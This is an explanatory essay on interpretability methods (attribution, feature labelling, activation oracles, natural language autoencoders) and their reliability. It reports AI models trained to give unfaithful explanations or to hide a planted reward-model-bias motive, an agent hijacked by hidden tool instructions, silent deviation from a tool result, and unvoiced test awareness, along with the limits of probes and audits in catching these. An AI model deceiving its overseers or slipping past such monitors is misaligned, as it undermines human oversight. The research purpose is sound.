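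Gradients can miss an input that clearly matters. Suppose the output *S*(*x*) equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising *x* from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x̄* to the actual input:

IG = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ *S*′(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*)) dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole line, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline, so a reader can't interpret a score without knowing which baseline was used.

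LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the target model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model, called a local surrogate, giving more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Suppose a model's prediction is 10 without either income or age, 14 with income alone, 12 with age alone and 20 with both. Income adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 6. Age adds 2 or 6, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the full rise of 10, but they don't show that 4 of those points came from the combination.

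With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, so software usually has to approximate. Someone also has to decide what "without income" means for a model that always expects an income, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Readable weights can also have the wrong sign, as happened in LIME's software.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies a language model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers. The model normally multiplies its final activation by this matrix to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and "Paris" already scores highest halfway through, the model seems to have settled on its answer by then. That interpretation assumes that middle layers store information in the format the matrix was trained to decode, which the multiplication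 doesn't test.

### Sanity checks for attribution maps

Attribution maps for images are easy to believe because they often highlight the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which uses no model, can produce very similar pictures. They devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of its training set, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

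Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction was soon unrelated to the original map.

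Later researchers found that these tests can't rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise would score very well, because two unrelated noisy maps never look alike. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

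Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they object that a method can fail the test for other reasons. The result about noise shows that a method can also pass the test without explaining anything.

### Pando: a test with planted rules

Sanity checks can expose a bad explanation but can't confirm a good one, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) avoided this problem by setting the right answer in advance. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden decision tree. Each input had ten named fields, and the tree used between one and four of them.

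A third of the models also learned to give the true rule as their reason (the faithful condition). Another third learned to give a false rule based on entirely different fields (the unfaithful condition), and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. In one example, a model's decision depended on low oversight, disabled logging and high risk, but its stated reason was an unauthorised user, a complex request and low trust.

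To test a tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's decisions and the tool's output for those ten inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. For plain questioning, the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", and let it continue. The table shows how often the predictions were correct, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points.

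| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain questioning | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
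| None, with a vote of decision trees in place of GPT | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves honestly. When they had no training in explanation, relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient, beat questioning by 3.3 points, and the gradient beat it by 1.5. When their explanations were false, the leads grew to 5.6 and 4.5 points, partly because GPT-5.1 did worse with those explanations than with no extra information. Compared with no extra information, relevance patching gained 4.7 points when the models were untrained and 3.7 when their explanations were false, while the gradient gained just under 3 in both cases. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

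The last row suggests some caution about these gains. It comes from a simple program that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. The program had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, but it used no information from inside the models and still came within 0.2 points of relevance patching in the unfaithful condition. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't use the examples as well as it could have, so a difference of a few points in accuracy may reflect how well it uses a tool's output as much as what the tool found.

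Other measurements strengthen the case for gradients. Zhong and colleagues checked which fields GPT-5.1 named in its rules, using F1, a score that penalises both missed fields and wrong ones. With no explanations available, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%, while the vote of trees reached 68.0%. They also analysed the tools' scores directly, without GPT-5.1. In the car-buying models, whether a field was part of the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, after allowing for which field it was and its value. For the logit lens this figure was about 2%, and 47% of the variation came from which field it was, so its scores mostly reflected what the input was about rather than what the model did with it.

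This setting was favourable because the model had only two billion parameters and the rules used clearly named fields, so the tools' failures are more informative than their successes. A tool that can't find a two-field rule here seems unlikely to find a hidden goal in a much larger model.

### A readable tool and a justified conclusion

The logit lens is one of the easiest tools in that comparison to understand, but an auditor using it learned almost nothing about the rule. Although the Pando experiment itself relied on GPT-5.1, whose workings nobody can follow, its conclusion about gradients is fairly well supported because the planted rule provided an independent answer and the direct analysis agreed. So understanding how a tool works is different from having good evidence for a conclusion drawn from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between measurement and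 claim as a separate kind of error, such as showing that a probe can detect a concept and then reporting that the network computes it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out the evidence a probe needs for progressively stronger claims. To claim that a property is readable from activations, it is enough to show that the probe ranks new cases well. Claiming that the probe is useful for prediction also requires showing that it beats a good predictor that sees only the text available at the same moment. Claiming that it works as an alarm requires fixing a threshold in advance and measuring missed cases and false alarms on whole tasks. Of the four settings Gao examined, two supported the prediction claim, two supported only the readability claim, and none supported the alarm claim.

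In one of the weaker settings, a tool's output contained hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, and the agent attempted each task ten times. A probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and so treats the result as provisional. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false alarm, from 5% per attempt to about 40% over ten if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Gao calculates that, however simple the probe is, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence.

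## What do machine-written labels for a model's internal features depend on?

A sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary of features from the target model's activations without labelled examples, so unlike a probe, it can find properties that no one has thought to look for. But the features come without names, and there may be tens of thousands of them, so researchers usually have one language model write a label for each feature and another score the label.

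### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the standard version of a sparse autoencoder, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, the calculation for an activation *h* is

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The first line, the encoder, gives every feature a strength, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each dictionary item by its strength and adds up the results to give an approximate copy of the activation, *ĥ*. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

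loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its copy. The second term penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. The TopK version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

For example, suppose the activation *h* is (2, −1, 0.5) and the dictionary has four items: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The encoder gives them strengths of 1.9, 0, 0.9 and 0.4. If *k* is 2, only the first and third are kept, and the copy is (1.9, −0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.27, nearly all of it from the third number, which is 0 in the copy.

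Every step is linear except ReLU and the selection of the largest strengths. Before ReLU, a feature's strength has the same form as a linear probe's score. But a probe learns its weights from examples of a named property, while an autoencoder learns them from a loss that rewards accurate copying and few active features, regardless of what the features mean.

The dictionary isn't unique either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the study of labelling scores, cites work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features. For the labelling study, van der Ben and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model. About 160 features are active on each token, so an average feature is active on roughly one token in 400. Finding out what a feature responds to therefore requires searching a lot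 of text.

### How one model writes a label and another scores it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, introduced automated labelling in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and other researchers later adapted it to autoencoder features. It has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large body of text and pick out passages where the neuron is very active.
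2. Show these passages to a language model (the explainer), with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model (the scorer) only the description and some passages, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

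OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Researchers now use several scores. The table gives the versions in van der Ben and colleagues' study.

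| Score | What the scorer does | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is, from 0 to 10 | Correlation with the actual activations |
| Detection | Decides which passages activate the feature, out of 10 strongly activating ones and 10 random ones where it is inactive | AUC; 0.5 is guessing |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | AUC; 0.5 is guessing |
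| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the label, from 0 to 2 | Average precision, which is high if the feature is most active on passages rated 2 and less active on those rated 0 |

In fuzzing and detection, the scorer only gives yes-or-no answers, so they take less compute than simulation. Purity works in the opposite direction from the others, by checking whether the most active passages express the concept. The scorer first rates the text without knowing the activations.

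### Does a feature keep its score?

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the labelling with one change. They used two target models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash wrote most of the labels and scored all of them. The changes were:

- **Corpus:** passages from the Pile (mostly web text, on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (also web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
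- **Sample:** five random samples of ten passages, drawn from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- **Explainer:** GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini Flash.
- **Wording:** three paraphrases of each label.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If one feature scores 0.8 on two runs and another scores 0.2 on both, all the variation is between features, so reliability is 1. If one feature scores 0.8 and then 0.2 while the other scores 0.2 and then 0.8, their averages are equal, so all the variation is within features and reliability is 0. Estimates from real data can fall slightly below 0. The guideline they follow treats reliability under 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. Each cell below lists Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

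| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

With simulation, a feature's score on one sample of passages is practically useless for predicting its score on another (−0.02 and −0.05). Detection did much better when the explainer changed (0.75 and 0.85). Features that scored well with one explainer's labels mostly scored well with the other's. But detection also did poorly when the sample changed, so it isn't reliable in general.

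A feature's simulation score can vary even when its label stays the same. For one feature of Pythia-160M, the explainer gave the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" from three of the five samples. The scores for those samples were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, a difference that must have come from the passages used for scoring.

A label can change with the corpus used to generate it, even when its score stays high. For one Apertus-8B feature, the explainer wrote a label about headings and titles from the Pile, physical properties from C4, attributed statements from Wikipedia and assembly code from GitHub. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Any one of these labels would give a reader a poor idea of what the feature responds to in the other corpora. Some features may behave differently in different kinds of text, but van der Ben and colleagues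 found unstable scores even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

They also estimated that, for simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounts for 59% of the variation in scores and the choice among three autoencoder designs accounts for less than 7%, though a table in their appendix gives 50% and 2%. So if one paper reports a higher score for its new design than another paper reported for an old one, the difference may come from the passages.

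However, the sampling result seems to be partly an artifact of this experiment. If the quality of each feature's passages were a matter of luck, the five samples should have had similar average simulation scores across the 239 Pythia features. Instead, the averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. For Apertus-8B they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Two different models are unlikely to produce such similar sequences by chance, so something in each sample probably affected all the features at once, perhaps because the software picked passages at the same ranks for every feature. The 59% may therefore overstate how much sampling matters in other pipelines.

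Such a shift wouldn't change the order of the features, but the order changed too. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten from the 239 features would, which is 0.4 features on average. An auditor who used these scores to pick the ten best-understood features would get an almost entirely different list from a new sample.

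How the scorer made predictions may also have added noise. The study defines simulation as making a prediction for each token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens.

These results concern reliability, not validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Likewise, detection could score 0.93 under rewording even if the labels were consistently wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues say they didn't test whether the scores measure interpretability. They also examined only one layer of each model and used Gemini Flash as the only scorer, so any consistent mistakes it makes would not have lowered the reliability figures. They recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples and reporting how well the results agree.

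### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested validity more directly in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each input token), while others had random embeddings too. A version of Llama 3.1 then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

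For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions scored relatively low. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. Labels for the resulting features scored near chance, so the scorer wasn't simply approving every label.

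Fuzzing did badly when van der Ben and colleagues tested whether individual features keep their scores, so it is a questionable choice for Heap and colleagues' study. But Heap and colleagues compared results across many features, which are steadier than individual scores, and they got similar results with detection.

This is probably because a random model's activations still carry information about the words in the input, which is also why a probe could detect sentiment in one. For example, a feature might be active only on the word "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" would then be accurate and score highly, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned a concept of Tuesday.

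Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features. In the random models it tended to stay low, with features active on one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found learned features in trained models, not that autoencoders fail to find them. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one explainer, but the control recommended earlier for probes, a randomised copy of the target model, takes little enough compute to use here too.

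### Does the model use what the label describes?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined OpenAI's highest-scoring labels. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, used GPT-3.5 to help write test sentences for each label, and checked the sentences by hand.

When a sentence contained something the label covered, the neuron was active only 64% of the time, and the label covered only half the cases in which the neuron was active. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Even among these top labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

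The scoring method helps explain this. It used ten passages, five where the neuron was very active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but the label is "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The label is wrong about one of the two years it names, yet it will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences to include everything the label covers.

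Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the target model's output in the way the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They ran the model on this prompt but gave selected neurons the values they have when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activity matched the relevant words.

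On most tasks, GPT-4's choices had about as much effect as random ones. Labels about numbers did better than random, but still far worse than simply matching neuron activity to words. That match is a statistic that needs no language model, so the more transparent method also worked better here. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron tested was enough to change the answer.

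This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the labels to decide which neurons to edit, though OpenAI had warned that its method describes only which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does downstream. The experiment also tested only neurons in one old model. Autoencoder features might do better because they are supposed to separate concepts that share a neuron, but that doesn't show that their labels would pass the same test.

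Even a correct label can be too vague to test. Huang and colleagues give the example of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a label that may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the vague phrase "related to".

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to show how features affect a model's later computation and output. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much one node raised or lowered another's value.

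To trace how features influence one another, researchers replace part of the target model. They usually keep the original attention, which moves information between tokens, and replace the parts of each layer that process one token at a time with transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the original part's output using a few active features. If the researchers also fix the attention pattern at its values for the prompt being studied, they can calculate one feature's influence on another by multiplying and adding.

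The substitute reproduces the target model's computation imperfectly, so researchers add what it misses back into the graph as "error nodes". If features supply 7 of the 10 units pushing towards the answer "Paris" and error nodes supply 3, then 30% of the direct push comes from something that has no label. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention pattern is fixed. And the substitute can reach the same output through different steps from the target model, so researchers need to check important arrows by changing the feature in the target model and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

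Circuit tracing produces graphs of a model's features, and the labels on the nodes usually come from the same top passages and the same kind of explainer as before. A graph can therefore have accurate arrows between badly named features, and a reader who sees "capital cities" leading to "Paris" may find it convincing for the wrong reason. In the Pando experiment with planted rules, circuit tracing did not reliably help find the rule.

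### Checking labels by hand

A label is a prediction about which text will activate a feature, and a person can test it without understanding the model that wrote it. The passages on which the feature was active are available, so anyone can read them, look at the activation strengths and decide whether the label fits. Defenders of automated labelling can therefore argue, with some justification, that nobody has to trust the explainer or the scorer.

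People can also correct an automated label score by reading the examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) compares these scores with sensitivity, which measures how reliably a feature responds to new passages written to activate it. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Inspection suggested that the way the new passages began might be the problem for three of them. Features with high sensitivity but label scores of 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable to a person reading the examples.

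But if the person reads only the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, she may make the same mistake as the explainer. She should also read passages that activate it weakly, text from another corpus, and sentences that fit the label but may not activate the feature (such as one containing "Thursday").

At two minutes per feature, one person would need about 2,200 hours to read through the 65,536 features of the Apertus-8B autoencoder. That is more than a year of full-time work for one layer of a fairly small model. Checking a random 300 would take her ten hours. If all 300 labels were right, she could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the whole set were wrong. About 650 labels could still be wrong, and she wouldn't know which.

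If an auditor's conclusion rests on 20 features, she can check those 20 by reading their examples. This works well for a positive finding, such as that a particular feature is active when the model writes insecure code, but badly for a negative one. If she searches the labels for "deception" and finds nothing, there may still be a feature that responds to deception but is labeled "formal correspondence". To rule that out, she would have to read the examples for features whose labels seem unrelated to deception.

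## When a language model reads another model's activations, whose knowledge does it report?

A feature label describes what one feature responds to across many texts. More than a hundred features may be active on a single token, and an auditor who has all their labels still has to work out what the combination means. A reader model skips this step by describing the activation in ordinary sentences. But the reader is also a language model, with its own knowledge of the world stored in its weights. If it reports that the target model links the United States with the dollar, it may have found that link in the activation, or it may have recovered only the words "United States" and added the dollar from its own knowledge.

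### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The first language models used to read activations needed no extra training. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies the activation of one token from the target model and pastes it into another run of a language model, often the same one. That run is processing a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the model then continues. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that pastes the activation into each layer in turn, and counts the method as right if any of the outputs contains the answer.

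LatentQA, also from 2024, adds training for the model that reads the activations. Researchers give this model activations, a question and the right answer, which they know because they have the conversation that produced the activations. For example, the target model may be instructed to act like a pirate, and the question may be about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder for each activation, and at an early layer the software combines the two:

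*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *v* is the target's activation, *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 2), then *h* has length 5 and the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of *v* but not its length.

A person can check this addition by hand, but the rest happens inside a large network. Karvonen and colleagues call the approach "black-box interpretability" and acknowledge that researchers using it can no longer trace how an answer came about. They also found that the oracle often answers when it has little information, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

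### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. A question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles of their own, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. Their natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor answers. If *z* is the verbalizer's description of an activation *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's prediction from it, training makes this loss small:

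loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor consists of the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by a linear map. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the ones from which the reconstructor best recovered the activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to recover activations more accurately from the descriptions the verbalizer currently writes.

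The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from *h̄* and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. It was usually between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still missing from the reconstructions.

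The loss doesn't measure whether the verbalizer's text is in English or true. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" for every legal text, and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" into a typical activation for legal text, the loss would be as low as if the verbalizer had written "legal". In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE rose. The summaries give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty for drifting from that style helps preserve it, but the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

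Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text, without any activations. It was prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text ended. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating one model's guesses about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### The models behind the evidence

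Besides the verbalizer and the reconstructor, the evidence for the method rests on several other language models.

| Task | Model | Check on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Write the summaries that start the training | Claude Opus 4.5 | No careful study of the biases |
| Pick out claims in a description and judge them against the input text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Generally reliable according to the team, with some errors |
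| Decide whether a description mentions being tested | A grader with a written prompt | 97% agreement with two authors on 186 descriptions |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Claude | Spot checks by hand, and a separate Claude grader |
| Investigate the model with the planted aim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The right answer is known |
| Grade the investigator's reports | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rubric tuned on 22 reports graded by hand |

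The 97% agreement is encouraging, but its value depends on how many of the 186 descriptions mentioned a test. If only six did, a grader that never flagged anything would also reach 97% agreement.

Other checks rely less on a model's judgement. To look for a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, the team altered the descriptions and measured the drop in FVE. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly. These changes would have broken a code hidden in the wording or order, so FVE would have fallen further. The tests would not detect a falsehood that the two models use consistently, because paraphrasing a false claim does not change what it claims.

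The team also edited descriptions to see whether this would change the target's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout one description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and pushed the target's activation in the direction of the difference between the two outputs. With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the edit worked only about half the time.

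In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the target's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. The target almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a push in a random direction did. However, the target's behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the target. They are weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because a person could have written both versions of the text without it.

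For some findings, the team had evidence from outside the autoencoder. They rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When the team studied the fault that made the model reply in Russian or another foreign language, they searched the descriptions for names of languages. In five transcripts, the language the model would switch to appeared well before the switch, while other languages hardly appeared. The faulty training data then confirmed the cause they had suspected.

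### The audit with a planted motive

In the audit described earlier, the target's training texts included documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the study, all reward models, which grade answers during training, share 52 biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it did. An auditing agent won if it showed that the target had information about these biases as a known phenomenon.

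According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, agents with the verbalizer but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the verbalizer won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that these were biases of reward models.

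The verbalizer also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents had only the texts from the first stage of training, search worked well and the verbalizer didn't help. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they tended to look in the data from later stages.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its own weights also contained information about the fictional study. When a description names the study, the name could come from the activation or from the verbalizer. Verbalizers for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. A verbalizer that only repeated what it learned in training should have mentioned reward models at either layer.

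This difference matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the information came from the target's training either way. It matters more if she wants to claim that the target was using the information at that moment. Even agents with the verbalizer failed at least 85% of the time, so an audit like this that finds nothing is poor evidence that the target has no hidden motive.

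### Did the model suspect a test, or did the verbalizer?

Writing one description takes several hundred tokens, so the researchers could not describe every activation. To look for unspoken suspicion that a conversation was a test, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations they examined, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations.

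Flagging a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, 22% of transcripts would be flagged (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The low flag rate in real conversations rules out such an error rate for ordinary text, but errors could be more common on benchmark problems, which have a recognisable format. Some descriptions referred to SWE-bench by name. The verbalizer, a modified copy of Opus 4.6, might have recovered the problem's format from the activation and then itself recognised the benchmark.

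Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. They think it has less opportunity to do this than a model answering a follow-up question, because it sees only one activation and not the whole conversation. Their test with more realistic prompts doesn't settle whether the verbalizer does this, because rewriting a prompt changes the text as well as any suspicion the text arouses.

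In a more informative test, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that separates prompts about being tested from similar prompts that don't mention testing. Adding it to the target's activations raised the flagging rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Subtracting the direction leaves the prompt unchanged, so a verbalizer that only recognised the benchmark from the prompt should have kept mentioning tests.

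The method also misses suspicion that the model states outright. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions mentioned it. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss one sentence in a response of several thousand tokens. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even when the researchers described tokens right next to it.

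### Confabulation, and why the reconstructor rarely catches it

Anyone can check a claim about the input text by reading the text. One description of the couplet about the rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Haiku 4.5 checked the claims in many descriptions against the original texts and found false claims at what the paper calls a substantial rate. This rate stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction, as measured by FVE, kept improving.

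Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, a passage about Korean historical records was described as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the passage did not cite. This false detail is still related to the right subject, so it can help the reconstructor produce an activation typical of text about Korean history.

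The researchers tested how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated one. These differences were noisy in single transcripts. Deleting a true claim might also leave the error unchanged if another sentence repeats it, so a reader can't dismiss a claim just because deleting it has no effect.

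Repetition is a somewhat better guide to accuracy. The researchers compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens and found that claims appearing in several of them were more likely to be true, so they recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. But all these measurements concern claims about the input. No similar check exists for a claim that the target is planning to mislead a grader, for example, so such claims might be false more often or less often.

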